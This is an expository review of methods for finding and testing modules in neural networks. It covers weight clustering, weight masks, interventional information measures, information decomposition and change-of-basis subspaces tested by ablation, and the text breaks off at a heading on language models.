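*Q* can also be high merely because neurons are redundant. Dropout raised *Q* more than either weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower *Q* by spreading functions over many neurons. With dropout, neurons became near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy can replace a neuron that dropout switches off. Copies are easy to cluster, but this redundancy has little to do with dividing a computation into parts. Redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable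 in the 2021 experiments.

Lange and colleagues point out that random wiring, the baseline for *Q*, may not be the right baseline for similarities between neurons. Nobody has established how similar two groups of neurons with unrelated functions would be by chance.

### Finding the weights a task needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started from a function and looked for the weights responsible for it. They argue that grouping neurons can be misleading because two computations may pass through the same neuron using different weights. The neuron then acts more as a shared connection than as part of either computation.

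The method freezes a trained network and gives each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. It then draws random masks that keep or delete each weight, and runs the chosen task with the weights that remain. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities to make the network succeed at the task, while a penalty lowers them so that weights the task doesn't need tend to be deleted. At the end, the weights with a probability above one half form the module. The masks can't rescale weights, because rescaling might make the network compute something new.

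Inverting the mask deletes the module and keeps everything else. If the module is separate, the network should fail at the module's task but still perform other tasks.

In one experiment, networks had to add two pairs of two-digit numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks learned two largely separate adders, although the same weights could have handled both pairs because the operation was identical. In an ordinary feedforward network, the mask for the first pair gave 100 per cent accuracy on that pair and 1 per cent (chance) on the second. Inverting that mask gave 20 per cent on the first pair and 94 per cent on the second. Inverting the mask for the second pair gave 92 per cent on the first and 21 per cent on the second.

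This is close to a double dissociation, in which ablating each of two parts impairs its own task and spares the other. The result was cleaner in an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, where the inverted mask for the first pair gave 2 and 100 per cent. The damage from the inverted masks is also evidence that the method found an adder the network already used, rather than assembling a new one by selecting weights. Deleting the weights of a new adder should not have damaged the original so badly.

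But separate modules can do the same kind of work. In another experiment, networks added or multiplied two numbers using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues compared the experiments and concluded that weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were.

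The method can find modules only for tasks that someone has thought to test. The results of inverting a mask are also clear only when the tasks share no weights, because otherwise deleting the weights for one task removes some that the other uses.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

Clustering the weights would be more informative if separate wiring guaranteed separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this by building the modules in. Each network in their main test had two recurrent modules of 25 neurons. Every possible connection existed within a module, but only a fraction *p* of the possible connections between modules. For this network,

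*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

so *Q* is 0 when the two modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when they are not connected at all.

Each module received one of two handwritten digits. The digit the network had to identify depended on whether the two had the same parity, meaning both were odd or both were even. The task has an efficient modular solution in which each module recognises its own digit and sends the other module only that digit's parity, which takes one bit.

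Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- They trained a separate network to identify each digit from the activity of a single module.
- They removed a module and measured how much harder it became to identify each digit from the remaining activity.
- They held one digit fixed, changed the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

Each measure gives a normalised score for the link between a module and a digit. Subtracting a module's score for one digit from its score for the other shows which digit it favours. The network's specialisation is half the difference between the two modules' results. It is 1 if each module encodes only its own digit, and 0 if both modules have the same preference.

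All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when *Q* was above 0.4, and they rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum. The formula helps to explain why. There are 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction. A *Q* of 0.4 corresponds to *p* = 1/9, or about 69 connections each way, which can carry far more than one bit. With a single connection each way, *Q* is 0.498. Going from 69 connections to one therefore takes up only the top fifth of the scale.

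Extreme separation also made the task harder. In the preprint, Béna and Goodman (2024) report that networks with the sparsest communication were about 60 per cent accurate, slightly above chance.

Specialisation depended on more than the connections between modules. It was weaker when the two digits tended to match, because recognising one then gave information about the other. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised when they were too small to recognise both. During a single run, modules with many connections between them became much less specialised as soon as they began to communicate.

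The measures may miss some kinds of specialisation. In networks with a separate output for each module, one module often made the decisions while the other supplied context, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their measures do not detect this division of labour. The measures were also applied only to the two built-in modules, so they could have missed functions that were spread across both. Even so, the experiments show that a fairly high *Q* is not enough to show that two groups of neurons do separate work.

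### A case where the procedure works

In 2025, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* described a pipeline that finds groups of neurons with clearly different effects on behaviour, but it first changes how the network is trained. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train small networks to move an agent around a grid. In some versions of the task, the agent had to reach a goal on a two- or three-dimensional grid while avoiding moving obstacles. In another, it had to go to the correct one of two keys.

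They gave each neuron a position and added a penalty on connections to training. Apart from an adjustable constant, the penalty for a weight *w* between neurons at distance *d* is log(*d*|*w*| + 1). Long connections are penalised more than short ones, and the logarithm makes the penalty lower for a few large weights than for many small ones with the same total size. At a distance of 1, the penalty is 2 log 2 = 1.39 for two weights of size 1 and log 3 = 1.10 for one weight of size 2. From time to time, they also swapped the most strongly connected neurons with others in the same layer if this lowered the penalty. They then removed the smallest weights and trained the network further without the penalty.

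To find the modules, they started with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to increase *Q*. The standard version tended to split modules between layers and worked poorly with inputs that connect to many neurons, so they left the inputs out at first and assigned them to groups afterwards. They then merged neighbouring groups whenever this improved the sum of two scores: the fraction of a group's weights that stay inside it, and how well the groups matched those found from correlations in activity. The groups were therefore judged by both the structural and functional definitions of a module.

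The final step was to set all of a module's parameters to −50, which was meant to disable it. This mainly suppressed movement along one axis. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in a network for the three-dimensional grid, and disabling a module in a network for the key task reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. Success rates fell in the obstacle tasks, but the proportion of actions that ended in failure did not rise, which suggests that the remaining modules still worked.

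Reversing the signs of a module's parameters did more damage than disabling the module, because the agent moved the wrong way instead of staying still. For up and down moves in the key task, the ratio of successes to failures was 37 to 1 before any intervention, 9 to 1 with the module disabled, and 1 to 103 with its signs reversed.

The connection cost made this possible by pushing different functions onto different neurons. With a weaker cost in the key task, disabling one module still reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent. The separation also lowered average success, which had fallen by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key task, by the time modules appeared. These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The results show that the procedure can find modules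 that line up with neurons, but not that ordinary training produces them.

### Neurons with more than one job

Even this pipeline did not always divide the network cleanly. In the key task, both navigation modules used the input that identifies the correct key, however high the connection cost, because the agent needs to know which key to approach whichever way it moves. The algorithm still had to put that input in a single module, so it assigned it to the one with the strongest connection to it.

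Shared hidden neurons are a more serious problem. Suppose neuron *a* serves only task A, neuron *b* serves only task B, and neuron *s* serves both. If the groups are {*a*, *s*} and {*b*}, ablating the first damages both tasks, while ablating the second damages only B. Task B then seems to depend on the module for A, but not vice versa. Moving *s* to the other group reverses this conclusion without changing the network.

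Putting *s* in a group of its own works if only a few neurons are shared, but not if most are. A neuron could instead belong partly to each group. The definition of *Q* that Lange and colleagues use allows this, though their experiments assigned each neuron to a single group. Partial membership describes the sharing more accurately, but removing the whole neuron still damages both tasks, and removing a fraction of its activity weakens its contribution to both.

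Neurons can be shared even when the tasks are independent. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* reports that recurrent networks developed neurons with mixed responses on a task with two independent memory channels, unless training penalised the information shared between groups of neurons. Both hidden units in the rotated two-path network are shared, so disabling either corrupts both outputs. Weight masks can still separate its paths, because the four weights attached to *x*₁ and *y*₁ are enough to compute *y*₁. But if the network has a second mixed hidden layer, the weights between the two layers carry both paths, so no mask can delete one path there without damaging the other.

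## Measuring the information that passes between groups

A large weight between two neurons, or a similarity in their responses, is only indirect evidence that they communicate. The 2022 group proposed measuring the communication directly, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

It isn't enough to count the numbers that pass along the connections. By that count, all neurons with the same number of incoming connections receive the same amount of information, whatever they do with it. But a neuron might react only to whether its input is positive. If that happens for 5 examples in 10, the input carries 1 bit that matters. If it happens for 9 in 10, the answer is easier to guess, and the input carries less:

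−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

If only a number's sign matters, the number carries at most one bit of information, however many digits the computer stores. A connection into a neuron that never activates carries no information, so a measure in bits can leave out unused weights.

Mutual information applies this idea to two parts of a network, *B* and *C*:

*I*(*B*; *C*) = Σ *P*(*b*, *c*) log₂ [*P*(*b*, *c*) / *P*(*b*)*P*(*c*)]

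The sum runs over every pair of values *b* and *c* that the two parts can take. *P*(*b*, *c*) is how often the two values occur together, and *P*(*b*) and *P*(*c*) are how often each occurs overall. If the parts are independent, *P*(*b*, *c*) equals *P*(*b*)*P*(*c*), every logarithm is zero, and the parts share no information. Unlike correlation, mutual information is zero only in this case, so it would detect that *x* determines *x*².

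### Shared bits without an exchange

Two parts of a network can have high mutual information even when no information passes between them. Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two completely separate paths. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the training pictures, the two counts tend to rise and fall together, so the paths have high mutual information.

We can't correct for this by measuring only what *B* and *C* still share once we know the input *A*, because in an ordinary network that quantity is always zero. The network is deterministic, so *A* fixes every activation and leaves nothing more to learn about *B* or *C*.

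This is the wrong answer when *C* uses *B*'s result. Suppose *A* is 345,789. *B* divides it by three to get 115,263, and *C* adds this to *A* to get 461,052. *C* depends on *B*'s division, but *A* determines the result of that division, so the corrected measure is zero. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, had raised the same objection for causal networks in general. If one cause is an exact copy of another, conditioning on the original hides the copy's influence.

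### Breaking the link with the input

The 2022 group's remedy was to intervene on *B*. First, run the network on the training data and record how often *B* takes each value. Then run it again, but replace *B*'s activity with values drawn at random from that record, regardless of the current input, and measure how *C* responds. The information exchanged is

Σ *P*(*b*) *P*(*c* | do(*B* = *b*)) log₂ [*P*(*c* | do(*B* = *b*)) / *P*(*c*)]

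Here do(*B* = *b*) means that we set *B* to *b* instead of waiting for the value to occur. In the duck network, changing one path's activity does not affect the other, so the exchange is zero, as it should be.

The researchers had no proof that this was the right formula. It came from intuition and seemed to work in a simple thought experiment with coin tosses. They were least sure which values to give *B*, and how often to use each. Any such measure depends on this choice. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) makes the dependence explicit for a related quantity by defining it relative to an "intervention protocol".

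*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) describes a similar, earlier formula, Ay and Polani's "information flow", which divides by how often *C* takes the value *c* on average under the interventions. The 2022 formula, read literally, divides by how often this happens in the normal run. The difference matters when an intervention produces a value of *C* that never occurs in the normal run. If *A* can be 3, 6 or 9 in the division example, *C* is normally 4, 8 or 12. But if *A* is 3 and we set *B* to 2, *C* becomes 5. Since *P*(5) is zero in the normal run, the 2022 formula gives an infinite result, while Ay and Polani's stays finite.

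Both formulas can also miss a real influence. Suppose *A* and *B* are independent random bits, and *C* is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Whether we set *B* to 0 or 1, *C* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because *A* is still random. Both formulas therefore give 0 bits, even though changing *B* always changes *C*.

Janzing and colleagues solve this by keeping track of the other causes. They imagine cutting the wire from *B* to *C* and feeding the loose end with random values that have *B*'s usual frequencies. The strength of the connection is

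Σ *P*(*a*, *b*, *c*) log₂ [*P*(*c* | *a*, *b*) / Σ *P*(*c* | *a*, *b*′)*P*(*b*′)]

where *b*′ is the random replacement. For XOR this gives 1 bit. It still gives 1 bit if *B* is an exact copy of *A*, when *C* is always 0 in normal operation, because cutting the wire would make *C* wrong half the time. The replacement is the same as in the 2022 proposal, but the calculation also uses the input that accompanied each response.

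*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that interventions disturb the system, so it is unclear how well they measure the flow of information in the undisturbed system. In a neural network, random replacements can create combinations of activations that no real input would produce, and the network's response to these may be poor evidence of how it normally operates.

### Searching for the modules

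To define modules using a measure of the exchange between two groups, the 2022 researchers suggested trying every division of the network into two groups and taking the one with the least exchange. The modularity score is the average exchange over all divisions, divided by this minimum. If two parts exchange nothing, the minimum is zero and the score is infinite. Very small groups send little information simply because they are small, so the calculation also needs a correction for them, which the researchers did not specify.

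The search would take an enormous amount of computation. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide *n* neurons into two groups, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ for only 64 neurons, and each division needs its own intervention runs. The researchers proposed estimating the average from a random sample of divisions and finding the minimum with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. Measures that are faster to compute, such as those based on weights, could guide most of the search.

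Measurements made without intervening on a network might also help narrow down where to intervene. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) found that such measurements could help identify which parts of a trained network to edit to change its output, though it calls the work an initial exploration.

The researchers also did not know how many modules to look for, or how to handle groups that span several layers and exchange information in both directions.

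### Rotating the two-path network

Mutual information between groups does not change if we rewrite the activations within each group in new coordinates, as long as we can reverse the change. For example, multiplying a neuron's activity by 10 relabels its values but does not change how often they occur. This invariance is an advantage over *Q* and the n-cut. However, mutual information can change if the new coordinates mix activations from different groups.

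In the two-path network, let each input be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The hidden units copy the inputs, so they share 0 bits. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives these values:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ after rotation | *h*₂ after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

At any time, exactly one of the two units is zero, and each is zero half the time. Either unit can therefore be used to tell whether the other is zero. Each unit alone carries 1.5 bits and the pair carries 2, so they share 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. The network still computes the same function, and its two computations are as separate as before.

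For these inputs, we could repair the measure by searching for the rotation in which the hidden units share the least information. But that fails if the inputs are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with equal variance. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the hidden units share 0 bits in every rotation, and low mutual information cannot single out the modules. Whether this method can identify the modules therefore depends on the data, even though the network is the same in both cases.

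The interventional measure does better on the Gaussian example because it also depends on how the next layer uses the hidden units. Before the rotation, changing *h*₁ has no effect on *y*₂, so no information passes from the first path to the second. After it, *y*₂ = 0.707(*h*₂ − *h*₁), and half of the variance of *y*₂ comes from *h*₁. For Gaussian variables the exchange is

½ log₂ (total variance / variance that remains when *h*₁ is fixed) = ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits

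A search over rotations could therefore recover the two paths by minimising this exchange, but a search over groups of neurons could not. The measure also handles the mixing network from earlier correctly, since no rotation of its hidden layer removes the exchange completely. The lowest total that passes from the first path to the second, summed over both layers, is 0.23 bits.

Adding up the layers can understate the mixing, though. With two layers, the total is lowest when each does half of the mixing, and it falls further as the network gets deeper. If ten layers each did a tenth of the mixing, the total would be only 0.04 bits, even though each output would still depend equally on both inputs.

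### Continuous activations

The formulas above that use sums apply to activations that take a limited number of values, but real activations are continuous. If one neuron's continuous activation exactly copies another's, the two share infinitely many bits, because each activation determines every digit of the other. To get a finite answer, one has to decide how much of that precision to count.

The 2022 researchers planned to sort each neuron's activations into about ten bins, which limits a neuron to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) instead adds Gaussian noise to every hidden layer, which hides small differences between activations. In small image classifiers, noise with a standard deviation below 0.1 had little effect on accuracy. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) adds noise to the weights rather than the activations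 and counts only the information that survives.

Adding noise or binning the activity can make the score depend on arbitrary choices again. Suppose a hidden unit's activity is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noisy value carries about 3.3 bits of information about the original activity. If we rescale the weights on either side of the unit so that its activity is 10 times larger, the network computes the same function, but with the same noise the figure rises to about 6.6 bits. Bins of a fixed width have the same problem, so the noise or the bin width must scale with the activity.

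Groups of neurons are harder to measure than single neurons because the number of joint states grows quickly with the size of the group. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) calculated an interventional measure called effective information for very small trained networks. They set each neuron in a layer to an independent, uniformly random value and measured the mutual information between that layer and the next. To make this possible for handwritten digits, they shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels, kept only five of the ten digits, and used hidden layers of six neurons.

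Even then, they needed ten million samples. In their tests with eight bins per neuron, the measure settled within that many samples only in layers of six or fewer neurons. Six neurons with eight bins each have 262,144 joint states, while ten would have over a billion.

Effective information changed most when the networks' error was falling fastest, so it responds to learning. But Mattsson and colleagues measured whole layers, so their results don't show whether it could find modules within a layer. Because effective information is calculated with every value equally likely, it measures what the connections could transmit, including signals they rarely or never carry, rather than what they transmit on the training data.

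### Information that only a group carries

XOR causes trouble because neither input reveals anything about the output by itself, while the two together determine it. Partial information decomposition was designed to separate such cases. As Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain, it splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

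*I*(*B*₁, *B*₂; *C*) = redundant + unique to *B*₁ + unique to *B*₂ + synergistic

Either source can supply the redundant part, but the synergistic part requires both. The information from *B*₁ alone is the redundant part plus the part unique to *B*₁, and likewise for *B*₂. Since all four parts must also sum to the total information, there are three equations for four unknowns, and one part needs a separate definition. A common choice sets redundancy to the smaller of *I*(*B*₁; *C*) and *I*(*B*₂; *C*). For XOR, both are zero, so the whole bit is synergistic.

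This choice gives a strange result for the two-path network with inputs of ±1 when the two hidden units are the sources and the pair of outputs is the target. Each unit carries 1 bit about the outputs, and together they carry 2. The redundancy is therefore 1 bit, which leaves 1 bit of synergy and no unique information for either unit, even though each unit carries a different bit and works alone. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the definition is not suitable in general, and report that the requirements behind some alternative definitions contradict each other.

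Interventions can solve this problem. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* that redundancy disappears if we set the sources to independent random values. Each source's unique contribution is then its own effective information, and synergy is whatever the sources contribute jointly beyond the sum of these. For the two-path network, this correctly gives 1 unique bit for each hidden unit and no synergy.

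Yang and colleagues also extend the method to groups of sources. Dividing a group further raises the total synergy by exactly the synergy among its new parts, so the method suits modules that contain smaller modules. But putting all the sources in one group always gives zero synergy, a loophole in any measure based only on the information that passes between groups.

The synergy still depends on the basis. With *y*₁ as the target, the original hidden units have no synergy. After the rotation, the synergy is 0.97 bits if we give each hidden unit its three possible values with equal probability. Yang and colleagues tested the method on small logical networks and a model that forecasts air quality, but did not use it to look for modules in a neural network.

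The standard decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of sources grows. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, counts 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable for six or more. Researchers therefore calculate only selected terms, use small subsets such as pairs, or use a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy.

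Jansma's own method decomposes the largest change that interventions can cause in the average outcome, rather than an amount of information in bits. It shows that the same mechanism can be redundant or synergistic depending on the data. For example, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. When the inputs are usually 0, setting either to 1 will probably change the output, so their influence is mostly redundant. When they are usually 1, changing the output generally requires setting both to 0, so their influence is mostly synergistic.

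In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified form of information decomposition to large language models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using a version for signals that change over time. While each model wrote 100 tokens in response to a prompt, they recorded the activity of each attention head as one number per token, the length of its output vector. They then calculated the synergy and redundancy between every pair of heads. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used expert subnetworks instead of heads.

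Synergy was highest in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones, a pattern that emerged during training. Two graphs were also drawn for each model, one with edges weighted by synergy and the other by redundancy. The redundancy graph was more modular in every model examined.

This does not show that the groups in the redundancy graph do separate work. Heads that process the same text can carry the same information without exchanging any, like the two paths in the duck network. The length of a head's vector also depends on an arbitrary basis, because it was measured before the output matrix. Stretching the vector along one axis at that point can change the measured synergy without changing what the model computes, since the output matrix can be adjusted to cancel the stretch.

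Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the importance of the heads by adding noise to them. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. This is evidence that the synergistic heads matter for mathematics, but a causal definition of a module would also require damaging them to spare some other ability.

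## Finding subspaces by a change of basis and testing them by ablation

To find computations that share neurons but are otherwise separate, we have to look for them in a different basis and then check that the network relies on what we find. Saha and colleagues fit a matrix that transforms a layer's activations so that one block of coordinates serves one function and another block serves a second. In their recurrent networks, they then ablate each block and measure which function gets worse.

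### Three levels of modularity

If *h* is a layer's activation vector, with *D* coordinates, the new coordinates are

*z* = *Qh* = [*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_res]

*Q* is a *D* × *D* matrix. The block *z*_A should contain what the network uses for function A, and *z*_B what it uses for function B. The residual, *z*_res, contains everything else, since a layer usually does more than A and B. Ablating A's block means setting *z*_A to zero and multiplying by *Q*⁻¹ to return to the neurons' coordinates.

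The three levels differ in the matrices they allow:

- **Unit-level modularity:** *Q* only reorders the coordinates, so each block is a group of neurons.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** *Q* is a rotation or reflection, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to one another.
- **Linear modularity:** *Q* is any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit, so the subspaces can meet at other angles. The condition number is the most that *Q* stretches any vector divided by the least, which is 1 for a rotation.

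Each level includes the one before it. The rotated two-path network, for example, fails at the unit level but passes at the orthogonal level.

Sometimes a rotation isn't enough. Suppose two hidden units hold *x*₁ along the direction (1, 0) and *x*₂ along (0.6, 0.8), which is 53 degrees away:

*h*₁ = *x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂, *h*₂ = 0.8*x*₂

The next layer recovers both inputs:

*y*₁ = *h*₁ − 0.75*h*₂ = *x*₁, *y*₂ = 1.25*h*₂ = *x*₂

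Setting *h*₁ to zero removes *x*₁ from the first output and leaves the second unchanged. But setting *h*₂ to zero damages both outputs, and the first becomes *x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂. No rotation lets us remove each input without affecting the other, because a rotation's blocks must be perpendicular and these two directions are not. A linear map with *y*₁ and *y*₂ as its coordinates does, and its condition number is 2.

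If this layer lies between two linear maps, the weights can absorb a matrix that makes the two directions perpendicular, giving an equivalent network that passes at the orthogonal level. In a residual stream that allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve angles, the result at the orthogonal level is stable. The result at the linear level is stable in both cases, except that the limit on the condition number depends on the coordinates.

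### Why the condition number needs a limit

The closer two directions are, the more a change of basis must stretch the space to separate them. At 11 degrees apart, the condition number of the change of basis is about 10. Removing one direction can then leave an activation vector up to five times as long as the original, which real inputs may never produce. If so, the damage from the ablation would be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

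Stretching causes a different problem when researchers judge a block by the distances between activation vectors. *Q* can magnify a faint signal until it dominates those distances, even if later layers hardly use that signal.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues penalize the condition number of *Q* when they fit it. For vision and language models, they build *Q* from a rotation, a positive stretch along each axis and a second rotation. This guarantees that *Q* is invertible, but does not by itself limit how unequal the stretches can be. Some fits on a vision model had condition numbers of around 10,000. Saha and colleagues report good separation across a wide range of condition numbers, and conclude that the separation doesn't depend on extreme stretching.

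### Scoring a double dissociation

In the recurrent networks, the fitting procedure searches for blocks that are sufficient for their tasks. It trains *Q* together with two linear readouts, one that must produce task A's correct answers from *z*_A alone and one that must produce task B's from *z*_B alone. The network might not use a block even if the block is sufficient, so the test is to run the network with that block set to zero at every time step.

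The double dissociation index summarises the damage:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0)

Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own block is removed, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop when the other task's block is removed. The index is the smaller of the two tasks' Δˢᵉˡ values minus the larger of their Δᶜᵒˡ values.

One experiment used ten recurrent networks, each with 256 neurons, that saw noisy evidence about motion and colour. A context signal told the network which of the two to report. These are the average accuracies with a linear *Q*:

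| Part removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing the motion block lowers performance by 36.4 points on motion and 3.6 on colour, while removing the colour block lowers it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

A perfect score is 1, but the highest these networks could reach is about 0.37. Each decision has two possible answers, so a network that has lost the ability and guesses is still right half the time, which makes the largest possible drop in accuracy about 37 points. A score of 0.28 is about three-quarters of that maximum. Scores for tasks with different chance levels are not directly comparable.

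Only the linear level found the two functions here. Neither groups of neurons nor rotations scored much above zero for any block size from 2 to 50 dimensions.

Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of each signal. These directions accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in motion and 76 per cent in colour, and were almost perpendicular. Yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a direction can carry information about a variable without the network depending on that direction.

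### Why some networks specialise their neurons

Earlier work had found that networks trained on many tasks developed specialised neurons with some activation functions but not with others. To investigate why, Saha and colleagues' main experiment on recurrent networks trained 256-neuron networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that should need different computations. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it receives two stimuli and responds in the direction of the stronger one.

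Some networks used softplus, log(1 + *e*ˣ), a smooth function whose output is always positive. Others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. All the networks reached above 95 per cent accuracy on every task.

For each neuron, the researchers compared how much its activity varied across trials of each task:

FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

This fractional task variance is 1 if a neuron's activity varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of the neurons scored above 0.5 in absolute value, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. By this measure, the tanh networks had little specialisation.

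Ablation gave a different answer at the subspace level:

| How the blocks were chosen | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks were already modular at the level of neurons. In the tanh networks, removing the most specialised neurons did so much collateral damage that the score was zero, but rotating the basis produced two blocks with clearly separate effects. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random guesses would succeed a fifth of the time. The highest practical score is therefore about 0.8, so the separation is almost complete in the softplus networks and partial in the tanh networks.

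In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) explain the difference by arguing that computations that might interfere with each other need perpendicular subspaces. If activities can't be negative, two activity patterns are perpendicular only when no neuron is active in both, because their dot product is a sum of terms that are all zero or positive. A penalty on activity strengthens the tendency to use separate neurons by discouraging unnecessary firing. With tanh, which allows negative activities, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both use both neurons.

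On this account, the activation function affects where the modules lie more than whether they exist. Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of computations in softplus and tanh networks, but the tanh groupings did not line up with neurons. The lesions they report were of neuron clusters in a softplus network, so their evidence for tanh came from patterns of activity. Saha and colleagues add a causal test with ablations in tanh networks.

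The fitting procedure weakens that test slightly because it selected partly for dissociation as well as sufficiency. Every 100 rounds, it measured how selectively the blocks affected accuracy, and at the end it kept the version with the best result. Computing the final scores on new trials guards against luck on particular trials, but not against the bias from selecting maps that produce this pattern.

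### Choosing the two functions

The method requires naming two functions in advance, and its result depends on which two are chosen. When Saha and colleagues compared DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the two stimuli, the highest score for any linear map was 0.05 with softplus and 0.00 with tanh. The scores were equally low when the second task added a cue to ignore one set of stimuli.

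These failures show that a flexible map doesn't always find a dissociation, which is reassuring. But they don't show that the networks lack modules for these tasks, because both tasks in each pair require comparing two stimuli. Damage to that step should affect both tasks, even if a separate module performs the comparison.

Driscoll and colleagues found parts of this kind in networks trained on 15 tasks. Tasks with a common step often shared a dynamical motif, their term for a pattern of activity that carries out one computation. For example, several tasks used the same ring of stable states to remember a direction. Ablating a cluster of neurons associated with delayed responses impaired only the tasks that required a delayed response. In a memory task, the ablation barely changed the activity while the stimulus was present, but disrupted the response. The useful units in these networks were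 steps such as remembering and responding, which a test that compares whole tasks can miss.

Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared their motifs, so the sharing wasn't due to a lack of space. This contrasts with the networks that learned two separate adders for the same operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending data to a shared module is hard to learn because the weights that route the data must also transform it. Driscoll and colleagues' tasks shared inputs and outputs, which may have removed that obstacle.

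Even with the right functions, the method handles only two at a time. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, and the results for each pair may not combine into a single division of the network. Saha and colleagues leave divisions into more than two functional blocks for future work. Such a division still could not give every feature its own block in a layer with more features than dimensions, because the blocks split the layer's *D* dimensions among them.

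### Content and style in vision models

For vision models, Saha and colleagues separated an image's content, such as its objects and layout, from its style, such as texture and colour. They rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 painting styles, producing 640,000 training images. Each image therefore shares its content with some images and its style with others.

They fitted *Q* by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of partners together and pushes those of other images apart. For one image, the loss for the content block is

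−log [exp(*s*⁺/τ) / Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ)]

Here *s*⁺ is the image's similarity to a partner with the same content, measured within the content block, and the *s*⁻ are its similarities to other images. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar of those other images. Because the partner has a different style, any style information in the content block tends to lower *s*⁺. The style block has a corresponding loss.

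The test used 100 new photographs in 100 new styles, so each image had 99 others with its content and 99 with its style. The researchers found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio divides the fraction of neighbours with the same style in the style block by the corresponding fraction in the content block. The content ratio does the reverse, and a ratio of 1 means that neither block has an advantage. These are the results for Swin-Base, a transformer for images:

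| Matrix | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Groups of neurons barely separated content from style, while linear maps separated them well, though far from completely. With the linear map, an input's nearest neighbour in the style block shared the input's content 69 per cent as often as its nearest neighbour in the content block did.

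Other transformers and several families of convolutional networks showed the same progression, but ResNets, a widely used convolutional family, did not. Even with a linear map, both ratios for ResNet-50 were only 1.17. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that is harder to separate linearly. The result fits that explanation, but we would also expect it if these networks did not separate content and style at all.

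### Syntax and meaning in language models

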